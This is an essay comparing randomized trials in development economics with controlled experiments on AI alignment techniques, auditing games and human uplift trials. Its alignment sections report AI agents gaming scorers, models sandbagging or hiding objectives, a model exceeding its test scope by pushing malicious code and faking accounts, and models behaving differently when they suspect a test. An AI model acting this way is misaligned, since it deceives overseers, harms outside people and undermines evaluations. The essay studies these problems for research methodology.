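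Vivalt's predictions for microcredit were only slightly better than a coin toss for most outcomes, but that is compatible with Meager's result. The sign of an effect is hard to predict when the average is close to zero, even if the effect varies little. If effects have a standard deviation of 0.05, about a third of places will have a negative effect when the average is 0.02, but almost none will when it is 0.20. Someone deciding whether to subsidize microcredit may not care much about the sign, since knowing that the effect is probably small is useful enough.

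### The same programme run by a charity and by the government

Vivalt also found that programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by charities or academics. The published version, Vivalt (2020), reports that this held even after allowing for study size. But governments may choose different programmes or work in harder places. A trial in Kenya avoided this problem by having the government and a non-government organisation run the same programme.

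The programme placed an extra teacher in a primary school on a short contract, at much lower pay than a civil servant's. Such teachers had done well in earlier trials run by charities. In western Kenya, their pupils scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than pupils of civil-service teachers. In 2009 the Kenyan government announced that it would hire contract teachers across the country, and Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues built an experiment into the plan, reported in *Scaling Up What Works* (2013). They selected 192 schools from all eight provinces and sorted them into groups of three similar schools. Within each group, they randomly assigned one school to get a teacher through the Ministry of Education, one to get a teacher through the charity World Vision, and one to get none.

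After 17 months, scores in the World Vision schools were about 0.18 standard deviations higher than in the schools without an extra teacher. In the ministry's schools, the gain was almost exactly zero. The difference between the two gains was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in one of the main analyses but only at the 10 percent level in another, so it is less certain than it looks. The researchers found no sign that the effect varied by region. The earlier result from western Kenya also held in the other provinces, as long as a charity was in charge.

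The ministry did manage to hire teachers. Of its 64 schools, 88 percent had a contract teacher at some point, compared with 86 percent of World Vision's. World Vision kept the posts filled for slightly longer, but Bold and colleagues calculated that this didn't explain the gap. Other differences may have mattered more. According to J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, 73 percent of World Vision's teachers were present in class, compared with 63 percent of the ministry's. Salary delays lasted two months for World Vision's teachers and three for the ministry's. World Vision was also more likely to send someone to check on a school.

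The researchers put much of the blame on scale. In October 2010, before the experiment had finished, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers under political pressure. Nobody had worried about a few dozen teachers on short contracts, but hiring 18,000 alarmed the national teachers' union, which demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them. The extra teacher was supposed to work harder because the school could decline to renew the contract. That threat became less believable once the union was fighting for permanent posts, especially to teachers employed by the government. In the ministry's schools, pupils gained less when their teachers felt represented by the union. This evidence is suggestive, because the researchers couldn't assign union sympathies at random. But a small pilot run by a charity could not have revealed the problem, because it appeared only when the programme became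 large.

According to J-PAL's summary, one version did succeed when the ministry ran it. Scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations where the ministry paid a higher salary, hired centrally and trained the school's management committee. Only four schools had that combination, however, so chance may account for much of the increase.

### Who agrees to host a trial

Meager's model and Vivalt's predictions can only use data from places that researchers have studied, and researchers don't pick those places at random. They need a partner who is willing to assign the programme by lottery, keep records and wait for the results. Such an organisation is probably better run than most, and it may have volunteered because it expected to do well. If the traits that make a place likely to host a trial also make the programme work better there, the trial results will overstate the programme's effect elsewhere,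 even if each is accurate for its own site. The economist Hunt Allcott calls this site-selection bias.

Suppose the effect is higher by b, on average, in places that host trials than in places where people will use the results. More trials of the same kind don't remove this bias. Even with endless trials, the expected squared error is b² + τ², where τ is the standard deviation of the effect across places. With τ = 0.15 and b = 0.10, the typical error can't fall below 0.18. The trials would also agree with one another about as well as they would without the bias, so a reader who checked only their consistency would miss it.

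Studies of microcredit and education give plenty of reasons to doubt that a result will hold elsewhere. The Financial Access Initiative says the microcredit researchers chose sites and partners opportunistically, which it considers reasonable when so little evidence existed. Pritchett and Sandefur note that money for trials goes mostly to a few relatively peaceful, democratic and very poor settings. Even in the Kenyan study, the ministry and World Vision chose the districts, partly according to where World Vision had offices. Because the lottery took place within those districts, the comparison between the two employers is still fair. But World Vision worked in only a small fraction of Kenya's districts, and its success there doesn't show what it could do in the rest. A funder who sees a good result from the one training programme that volunteered for a lottery should likewise expect somewhat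 less from the programmes that didn't.

### Results that expire

A result may also fail to hold in the same place a year later. This risk is especially high for trials of AI products, which are becoming much more common in economics. According to the Center for Global Development's *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), AI-related studies are on course to make up one in five newly registered trials in the field, up from one in thirty less than four years earlier. They test products such as tutoring software for pupils and advice services for farmers.

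The note covers 741 of these projects with usable dates, and their trials were planned to last 11.3 months on average. In that time, the leading AI companies release more than three generations of models. With planning, the whole process can take two years or more, and by then the company may have withdrawn the tested model. The transfer formula treats differences between places as random, but differences between generations of models are systematic, since newer models are generally more capable. A trial of an old model may therefore understate what a new one would do for pupils. It could also miss a harm that only a more capable model can cause, so expiry also matters for anyone who tests an alignment method on today's models and hopes to use it on later ones.

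The control group also changes during the trial, because pupils or farmers who don't get the researchers' tool can start using a general chatbot on their own. The trial then compares one AI product with another, and a finding of no difference could mean that neither product helped or that both helped equally.

Faster trials are a partial remedy. In Sierra Leone, Fab AI and Google DeepMind tested AI-guided learning on more than 1,700 secondary-school pupils in eight weeks and found a gain of 0.26 standard deviations in mathematics. But writers at the Center for Global Development point out that a new model could make even a quick result irrelevant within weeks or months. They suggest adding a third group that gets a cheaper version, or one that runs on most phones, so that the trial also tests what a government could afford to provide. They also want researchers to design trials whose findings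 hold for more than one model, and say economists still lack best practices for this.

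## Controlled experiments on alignment techniques and how far their results carry

Researchers can test an alignment technique by training two identical copies of a model in the same way except for that technique. Unlike economists, they don't need hundreds of subjects to average out the differences between them. Training does involve random choices, such as the order in which a model sees its examples, so two runs of the same procedure produce slightly different models. To account for this, researchers can repeat each procedure a few times and compare the averages.

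Such experiments are cheap enough to run by the hundred. In 2026 Anthropic published two studies in which AI agents ran them with little human help, and both found large effects. The researchers also tested the best-performing techniques on new tasks and new models, which gives some evidence of how well the effects carry over.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to train AI systems that know more than they do. They could not mark those systems' answers reliably, and a system that learned from their marks might learn their mistakes. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied a small version of this problem, with a weak AI model in place of the human supervisor. The weak model has 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). It labels a set of examples and gets some wrong. A stronger model with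 4 billion parameters then learns from those labels. The aim is to find a training method that makes the stronger model better than the weak one.

In the main task, a model reads two replies to a chat message and predicts which one people preferred. The researchers have the correct answers, so they can also train a copy of the student on those and find out how well it could have done. They use this to define a score:

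performance gap recovered = (W − T) / (C − T)

T is the weak teacher's accuracy, W is the accuracy of the student that learned from it, and C is the accuracy of the copy that learned from correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the copy 80 percent. A student that reaches 65 percent has recovered 0.25 of the gap between them, and one that reaches 79 percent has recovered 0.95.

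Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which recovered 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed ideas, ran experiments and posted their findings to a shared forum. They reached 0.97 after five days, or 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. One of their simpler techniques scored 0.75. It trained the student only on the half of the examples whose labels best fitted patterns the student had already formed, because a label that clashes with those of similar examples is more likely to be wrong.

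The scores compare the techniques fairly, because the teacher, student and data were the same, but they are a poor comparison of people with agents. The agents put in far more hours and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were gradually practicing on the test itself. They also raised their scores without solving the problem, by exploiting regularities in the data or weaknesses in the scoring. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, but they hadn't predicted any of these tricks. Such shortcuts are usually detected with test questions from harder or different sources, but some of them worked on those questions too.

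A better check is to try a technique on another kind of task. In the study reported in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), researchers took two methods that had done well on chat and applied them to judging whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not to change the methods. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about double the coding result of the best human-tuned method. The other method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in coding. It relied heavily on the student's own judgments before training, which were much poorer for code.

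The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's own training system. The gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the technical report shows that it had recovered 0.78 on the chat task, well below the best. The method used the student's initial preferences between replies to correct the teacher's labels, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to be useful. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured the preferences badly, since they tried only one quick way of asking for them.

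One failed attempt with one method can't show that the agents' techniques generally fail in production. But it resembles what happened with the Kenyan contract teachers, who helped pupils when a charity employed them but not when the ministry did. A technique can work as reported and still depend on conditions that its next user can't supply. The researchers' explanation makes the failure more useful than a null result alone, because another developer can check how clear a model's preferences are before trying the method.

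### Ten failures and a withheld test

In the later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) dealt with some of these weaknesses. They gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents one failure at a time to work on, such as deception or flattering agreement with the user. The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score. They set the same limit for every method, about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and rejected any that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

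The researchers measured each failure with three to five public tests and combined the results with a geometric mean, which scores uneven results lower than an ordinary average would. A method that closes 90 percent of the gap on one test and 10 percent on another averages 50 percent, but its geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30 percent. A method that fails to improve one of the tests scores zero overall. Penalizing uneven results matters because agents will learn the quirks of a test if that is the easiest way to do well on it. When the researchers let the agents work towards a single test, the improvement didn't generalize.

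Another problem is that the agents scored about 150 methods for each failure, and the best of 150 noisy scores is probably too high. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about 3 points, the winner would look about 8 points better than it was. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, evidently in the hope of a luckier score.

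A fair check of a method needs a test that played no part in choosing it. For every failure, the top method beat the untrained model on such a withheld test. The researchers then used that test to choose which of the leading methods to examine further, so it could no longer serve as a clean check on the chosen ones. For that check they used Petri's simulated scenarios, where the chosen methods reduced bad behaviour in almost every comparison. The agents had developed the methods on models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger, but even those were small next to a frontier model.

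A second experiment was closer to production. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. With only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The comparison is biased in the agent's favor because the agent used Petri to search for a solution, and the 65 percent is its best Petri score from more than 50 attempts, not confirmed on a withheld test. The score also covers only the ten failures, while a released model has to behave well in many other ways.

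Chen and colleagues name further limits. They didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could undo them. A method may have harmed abilities that nobody measured. Some failures might appear only when an agent works for days, and a 30-minute training run followed by a short test would miss them.

A human team carries out a project only once, but researchers can restart a team of AI agents from scratch with different instructions. Chen and colleagues ran 30 projects that began with an experienced safety researcher's idea and 30 that began without one, on the same failures and models. The two groups did about equally well. In the earlier study, giving each agent a different vague starting point helped a lot, because agents without one soon converged on similar ideas. These are real experiments on how to organise research, but they cover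 only research that a computer can score.

### Tests with a planted answer

Some alignment techniques are meant to find out whether a model has a hidden goal or is concealing an ability. Researchers can't test such a technique on an ordinary model, because nobody knows what the model is hiding, if anything. They instead use an auditing game, in which one team trains a model to have a secret and another team, which doesn't know the secret, tries to discover it.

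In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game in which teams of auditors tried to find a model's hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of four teams found the objective. That was good evidence that auditors could find this objective in this model, but it couldn't show how often they would find other hidden objectives. The same people also couldn't play again once they knew the answer.

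In a second game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors tried to detect sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability on a test. If a dangerous model did this, a developer might release it with too few safeguards. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and could add odd but harmless habits to any of them. The auditing team had 160 working hours to decide which models were sandbagging, and a referee enforced the rules and judged the team's evidence. The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly, and they wrongly identified all three normal models as sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

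Someone tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19 percent of the time, so the result doesn't prove that the auditors' methods were worse than chance. Taylor and colleagues say there were too few models to give a reliable success rate. The game did show that the models' harmless habits led the auditors to raise false alarms. It also showed that training a sandbagging model on one correct answer restored its full performance. Some models that weren't sandbagging improved too, so this technique works better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

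Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent that can start afresh, so that they could get more than one result per game. They planted 14 behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to one country, using two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit it. This produced 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and then made ten guesses. It found the behaviour 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and 58 percent of the time with the best tool, which has a second AI model write varied passages for the model under investigation to continue.

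This is about as clean as a comparison between tools can be, since the agent and the models it investigates stay the same and only the tool changes. But the effect depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool worked very well on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and anyone who had tested only easier models like these would have confidently recommended the tools. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing, nine of the twelve extra tools lowered the success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points.

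Nobody knows which of these models, if any, resembles one that develops a bad goal by accident. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models with planted behaviours and found that planting a behaviour leaves much stronger marks in a model's internal workings than ordinary training would. An auditor may therefore find a planted secret more easily than a natural one. But Taylor and colleagues point out that a team trying to fool the auditors may build a model that is harder to catch than an accidental sandbagger, whose written reasoning might reveal the sandbagging.

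### When a model recognises the test

Children in a school experiment may work harder because adults are watching. If the treated and untreated children both do so, the comparison may still be fair, but it measures the treatment's effect on children who know they are in a study. The concern is more serious with AI models, because a dangerous model might behave well only when it detects a test.

A real incident in July 2026 gave researchers an unusual chance to study this. The UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual safeguards off. The model was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In one run, it submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment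 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the model from the moment before its attack with different information. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary, so the researchers could edit the summary and let the model continue from there, this time with a simulated internet. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even though it usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Economists can never rerun a decision in this way, and the results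 are strong evidence that the model's behaviour did not depend on missing a few facts.

The researchers then built 100 simulated scenarios to compare models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, while the newer Claude models in the study did so in between 0 and 1 percent. Mythos 5 remarked in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, and the newer models did so much more often. The difference in attempts may therefore overstate the success of Anthropic's alignment training.

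A little arithmetic shows why this prevents a firm conclusion. The attack rate that researchers observe is:

observed rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

A model's observed attack rate is sa + (1 − s)b, where s is the share of runs in which it suspects an alignment test, a is its attack rate in those runs, and b is its attack rate in the others. A model that suspects a test in 95 percent of runs, never attacks in those runs, and attacks in 20 percent of the rest has an observed rate of 1 percent. A well-aligned model that attacks in 1 percent of runs whatever it suspects would have the same rate. The first model would be far more dangerous in real use, where there may be fewer signs of a test. Looking only at runs in which a model voiced no suspicion isn't enough to tell the two models apart, because few such runs may remain and a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

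Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not attribute the fall to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains it. Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32 percent of runs, but in 89 percent of runs its reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated. A model that treats its victims as imaginary might attack more freely than it would in real life.

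Researchers can deliberately vary how aware a model is that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude models tend to cheat and added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 percent for Fable 5.1. The work took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line may also work as a hint to behave, apart from anything it reveals about the situation. Still, this design measures the effect of awareness directly, unlike counting how often models mention tests.

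Anthropic found that awareness of being tested had shaped some substantive choice in 43 percent of its audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. It got these figures by inspecting the models' internal workings as well as their words. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, a reader can't tell how far to discount a good result.

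Experiments that compare treated and untreated copies of a model have the same problem. A training method might teach a model to recognise tests rather than to behave well, and the treated copy would then beat the untreated one on every test. Chen and colleagues guarded against this in the Opus 4.8 experiment by rejecting any method that made the model more aware of being tested. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how either copy would behave if it didn't suspect a test.

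### Trials on people

A human uplift trial measures how much an AI model helps people perform a task. Researchers give some participants access to the model, withhold it from others and compare how well the two groups do. Developers can use the results to judge how dangerous the model would be if misused and how strong its safeguards need to be.

The biology company Active Site ran the best-known example in 2025. By the middle of that year, AI models outscored most experts on written virology tests, and many people expected them to greatly help novices in a laboratory. Active Site recruited 153 novices and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. For eight weeks they attempted basic laboratory tasks of the kind involved in reconstructing a virus. The AI seemed to help with some individual steps, but it made no significant difference to how many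 novices completed all three core tasks. The result surprised most of the experts who had made forecasts.

A trial of this size can miss a fairly large effect. With about 76 people in each group and a 10 percent success rate in the control group, about 27 percent of the AI group would have had to succeed for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference. One of the researchers, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, adds that the participants may not have used the models well. For example, 40 percent of them never uploaded a picture, though the models could have used pictures to work out what had gone wrong. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a leading written test, and took a team of four more than a year. Developers launched four new frontier models during the trial.

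Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run such trials. Many of the difficulties they described were familiar from economics. Participants differ in how well they use AI, and they get better at it over time. Others are newer. A company may update a model halfway through a trial, so that participants in the same group receive different treatments. The task may also cover only one of the ways a model could help a criminal, in which case even a sound result would be weak evidence about the overall danger. The same design could test a safeguard by giving one group a protected model and the other an unprotected one. That would show how much the safeguard hinders people who are trying to get past it, which no test on the model alone can measure.

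### From tested models to more capable ones

A well-run comparison of two copies of a model gives a developer good grounds for saying that a technique caused the difference in their measured behaviour. If the difference also appears on a withheld test, on other kinds of task and in a larger model, it probably isn't an accident of one dataset. Few claims about development programmes have such strong evidence. But people who fund alignment research mostly care about models that are more capable than any in the experiments.

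One obstacle is that experiments can miss rare failures. If 300 independent runs produce no attack, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a model would attack about 10,000 times in a million similar tasks. More runs reduce this uncertainty, but only for failures researchers already know how to provoke. Chen and colleagues note that a failure may be too new or too minor in today's models for anyone to have written a test for it, and may become dangerous only in later models.

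A deeper limitation of the score in the weak-to-strong study, the performance gap recovered, is that researchers need correct answers to calculate it. They need them both to train the student whose accuracy is C and to measure the other terms. Researchers have these answers in experiments with small models and chat preferences. If a future system knows more than its supervisors, nobody will have a complete set of correct answers, so nobody will be able to calculate the score in the case the experiment is meant to represent. Supervisors would have to rely on the method because it worked in cases they could check.

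Much of alignment research is already hard to check, so Bowkis and colleagues expect it to contain errors that nobody spots. Chen and colleagues cite this argument as a reason for choosing problems that ready-made tests can score. Their success with those problems therefore provides little evidence about problems that are hard to check.

One hope is to proceed in many small steps, with each model helping to align a slightly stronger one. The experiment with Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 was a very small step of this kind, since the two models scored 156 and 158 on an index of general capability compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Small steps are easier to check, but more of them are needed. If each step had an independent 95 percent chance of preserving good behaviour, ten in a row would all succeed only about 60 percent of the time. Nobody has measured the actual chance, and an experiment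 on one pair of models can't establish it.

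## Interventions that act on a whole system

Researchers can't copy a national economy or a research field the way they can copy a model. When a government opens its borders to trade, or a theorist persuades most of a field to work on a new problem, the change reaches nearly everyone who could have served as a comparison. Some development economists believe that their colleagues' preference for trials has drawn attention away from such changes, especially from economic growth. If they are right, funders of alignment research could be making a similar mistake.

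### The argument for growth

Pritchett (2019), in *Big Picture and Big Questions in Development*, describes an argument with a World Bank team about a water project in rural India. The team would have counted the project a success if every household had safe water within half a kilometre. Pritchett wanted every household to be able to take a hot shower at home. In Pritchett's view, aid agencies set such low targets that small programmes seem to be enough, and then ignore anything people gain beyond the target. Pritchett argues that the proper goal is national development, which means a productive economy, capable public organisations, politics that respond to citizens, and equal treatment of different social groups.

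John Halstead and Hauke Hillebrandt (2020) applied this view to charitable giving in *Growth and the case against randomista development*. They argued that growth has done the most to reduce poverty, and that trials can't test the national policies that produce it. Donors who fund only what trials have tested will therefore miss the largest gains, as long as research and advocacy have a reasonable chance of changing those policies.

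For the claim about poverty, Pritchett compared poverty rates with median incomes in about 800 national surveys from different countries and years. Median income alone accounted for 96 percent of the variation in the share of people living on less than $1.90 a day, and for nearly 99 percent at a poverty line of $5.50 a day. Over periods of ten years or more, changes in the median accounted for 93 percent of the variation in how poverty changed.

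Pritchett acknowledges that part of this fit is built in, because the median and the poverty rate describe the same distribution of incomes. If incomes follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as they roughly do in many countries, the link is:

poverty rate = Φ(ln(z/m) / σ)

Here z is the poverty line, m is the median income, σ measures how unequal incomes are, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. If the median equals the poverty line of $1.90, half the population is poor. With σ = 0.7, doubling the median to $3.80 cuts the poverty rate to 16 percent. At that median, the rate would be 12 percent if σ were 0.6 and 19 percent if σ were 0.8. Some link between the median and poverty is therefore inevitable, but the fit is so close because countries differ much more in their medians than in the shapes of their income distributions.

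These figures don't show what an extra dollar would achieve. If every country gave its children the same cheap vaccine, the vaccine would explain none of the difference between their death rates, but it could still be an excellent purchase. Halstead and Hillebrandt overlook this when they suggest that deworming explains too little of the difference between rich and poor to be the best way to raise poor people's incomes. They also cite a survey of 4,000 people in three Indian states, in which only three credited a charity with helping them out of poverty. That could mean that charities did little good there, or just that they reached few people.

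The claim about trials is easier to accept. A country has only one exchange rate and one set of tariffs at a time, and other countries differ from it in too many ways to make a good control group.

The possible gains from growth are also far larger than those from any programme. Graduation, an anti-poverty programme that gives very poor households assets, training and other support, returned about $1.60 for every dollar spent in trials in six countries. Spending $1 billion on it in Ethiopia, which has about 100 million people, would produce benefits worth about $16 per person. Halstead and Hillebrandt value China's faster growth after 1977 at $14 trillion.

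### The estimate for an Indian policy institute

A large gain matters to a donor only if the donor can make it more likely. Pritchett's example is the Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations, a policy institute in Delhi that the Ford Foundation supported. By many accounts, its research and advocacy helped prepare the way for India's economic reforms of the early 1990s. India's economy began to grow faster around 1993 and again around 2002, and Pritchett estimates that Indians gained $3.6 trillion compared with the earlier growth trend.

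The estimate, which Halstead and Hillebrandt quote, supposes that the foundation gave $36 million and multiplies three numbers:

expected benefit = p × q × gain

The grant raised the chance that India would have an effective institute by p, and such an institute raised the chance of the reforms by q.

| | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| p, effect of the grant on having an institute | 50 percent | 10 percent |
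| q, effect of the institute on reform | 10 percent | 1 percent |
| Gain from faster growth | $3.6 trillion | $3.6 trillion |
| Expected benefit | $180 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Benefit per dollar given | $5,000 | $100 |

For comparison, Pritchett assumes that girls' education returns 20 percent, which he calls very optimistic. At that rate, the same $36 million would have brought a gain of $7.2 million.

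The grant would have paid for itself if it had raised the chance of faster growth by only one in 100,000. But p and q are guesses. Pritchett's pessimistic figures imply a combined effect of one in 1,000, and no data rule out one in a million, which would make the expected benefit only ten cents for each dollar.

The size of the gain is also in doubt. About $2.5 trillion of it comes from the second acceleration in growth, after 2002. In *Good Economics for Hard Times*, Banerjee and Duflo describe an improvement in Indian manufacturing after 2002 that seems unrelated to any policy. They also point out that India had been gradually opening to trade since the 1980s, so nobody can know how it would have grown without the 1991 reforms. Counting only the first acceleration leaves $1.1 trillion, which would still be a return of about $30 per dollar under the pessimistic assumptions. In *Economic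 growth, to a non-development economist friend*, Pritchett puts the gain from both accelerations at about $2 trillion.

A more serious problem is that Pritchett picked a country that had already succeeded. A foundation deciding in advance would have to consider all the institutes it might support, including those whose governments would ignore them.

A reader of Halstead and Hillebrandt's post pointed out that the calculation also leaves out harm. Suppose, in the pessimistic case, that an institute has a 1 percent chance of causing faster growth in the country and a 0.9 percent chance of causing an equally large loss. The expected benefit falls by nine-tenths, to $10 per dollar. If the chance of a loss is 1.1 percent, the grant does more harm than good on average. So the donor needs to be right about whether the institute's influence is helpful or harmful, as well as how strong it is.

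Halstead and Hillebrandt treat the result as tentative. Under assumptions less favourable to growth, work backed by trials is roughly as effective as work on growth in their spreadsheet. They asked for about four person-years of research to look for specific opportunities, and predicted that researchers would find some substantially better than the charities GiveWell recommended.

### Whether economists know how to cause growth

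Banerjee and Duflo (2020) argue in *How poverty ends* that poor countries should try to raise living standards with the resources they already have instead of trying "in vain to boost growth". Economists can name policies to avoid, such as those that cause hyperinflation, but few governments still choose such extreme policies. In 2006 the World Bank set up a commission on growth, led by the economist Michael Spence. Its 21 leaders and experts consulted 300 academics and found no general recipe for growth.

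Banerjee and Duflo compare economic growth with deworming. Kenyan children who got two years of treatment instead of one earned about 20 percent more as adults. Even at Kenya's fastest recent growth rate, 4.5 percent a year, average incomes would take four years to rise that much, and nobody knows how to produce such growth. They admit that the benefit might shrink if every child were treated, because some of the treated children may have taken jobs that would otherwise have gone to others.

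Sachs rejects the idea that the ingredients of growth are a mystery. Pritchett replies that China, India, Vietnam and Indonesia changed their policies to speed up growth, partly on economists' advice, and then grew faster. Venezuela's leaders ignored warnings, and its economy collapsed as economists had predicted. A recommendation can be worth following even if it doesn't work everywhere, just as a medicine can be worth prescribing if it helps only a third of patients.

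Pritchett has a stronger case for warning countries against harmful policies than for recommending policies to speed up growth. He cites evidence that growth collapses are easier to predict than accelerations, and his own research with colleagues found that standard policies were poor predictors of accelerations. Warnings might still be valuable. Hillebrandt cites research in which a fifth of countries still had policies that were clearly bad for growth, though that was close to a record low.

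The two sides also disagree about how much poor countries can achieve without growth. Banerjee and Duflo credit better newborn care, vaccination and malaria prevention for the fall in child deaths even in countries that grew slowly. Halstead and Hillebrandt's figures suggest that growth and public health both matter. Public health improvements since 1950 have added about eight years to life expectancy at a given level of income. Growing from $1,000 to $32,500 a head, as South Korea did in 60 years, is associated with a gain of more than 20 years. A government that doesn't know how to increase growth could still achieve the smaller gain from public health.

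Governments can also test some national policies in parts, for example by subsidizing foreign investment in randomly chosen regions. But such a trial can mislead if the regions affect one another. Suppose that 20 regions have 100 factories each and the government subsidizes ten of them. Each subsidized region gains 20 factories, but 15 of those would otherwise have been in an unsubsidized region. The subsidized regions then have 120 factories each and the others have 85, so the subsidy appears to add 35 per region. If the government subsidized every region, none would draw factories from another, and each would gain only five.

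Other policies fall between a village programme and a growth strategy. A staff member at the charity evaluator GiveWell told Halstead and Hillebrandt in a reply that it was looking into alcohol control, lead paint and pesticides. GiveWell could draw on existing research on these topics, whereas growth depends on many things at once.

National policy can do enormous harm. Halstead and Hillebrandt cite estimates that the 20 largest accelerations in growth were worth $30 trillion and the 20 largest slowdowns cost $35 trillion. Pritchett concedes that economists' recommendations seem to have failed in Latin America's "lost decades" and in some former Soviet countries. Halstead and Hillebrandt answer that critics can't complain both that economists have no influence and that their influence is dangerous. That is fair, but a critic can consistently believe that economists are influential and often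 wrong. A bad national policy also affects everyone and may be hard to reverse, unlike a bad programme that can end after a trial in a few dozen villages.

A reader also raised a political objection in a comment on the post, arguing that outsiders who lobby for growth policies are claiming to know better than a country's voters what is good for them.

### Alignment research that resists trials

Much alignment research, like tariff policy, is hard to test. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith asks whether people could hand this work over to AI systems. To do that, people would need to tell good research from bad, so Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people judge it.

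| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Whether a chosen figure improves | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding that a model trained to write insecure code also misbehaves in other ways |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Working out how a future system might come to deceive its developers |

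Numerical results are the easiest to judge, but they can mislead without other scientific checks. When Bowen Baker and colleagues trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning, the model kept cheating but learned to hide it. A count of the expressed intentions alone would have suggested that the training worked. The researchers discovered the hidden cheating by also checking the model's behaviour, which is an example of what Carlsmith calls normal science.

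Carlsmith calls research conceptual if it can't be tested, regardless of how abstract it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense, because people could check its mathematics and predictions. Carlsmith's examples of conceptual alignment research include early arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous, attempts to define agency precisely, and overall plans for safety. Some of this work contains mathematics, but a proof can't show that its assumptions describe real AI systems.

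In normal science, an experiment can show that a well-argued claim is wrong. People who judge conceptual research can rely only on further thought and argument, and they have to act before they learn the answer, if they ever do. Carlsmith observes that people have a poor record in such subjects, including philosophy and some political debates, where disagreements can last indefinitely. Philosophers often agree about which papers are good, but much less about which conclusions are true. A funder can therefore learn whether experts admire a piece of conceptual work but still not know whether it is right.

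Ideas sometimes become testable later. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that people could supervise very capable AI systems by having two of them debate a question in front of a human judge. Researchers can now assign one AI the right answer to defend and another a wrong one, and see which the judge believes. A funder who had insisted on such evidence in advance would have turned down much of the early work, but would also have avoided ideas that led nowhere. We can't tell how many of those there were by looking only at the successes.

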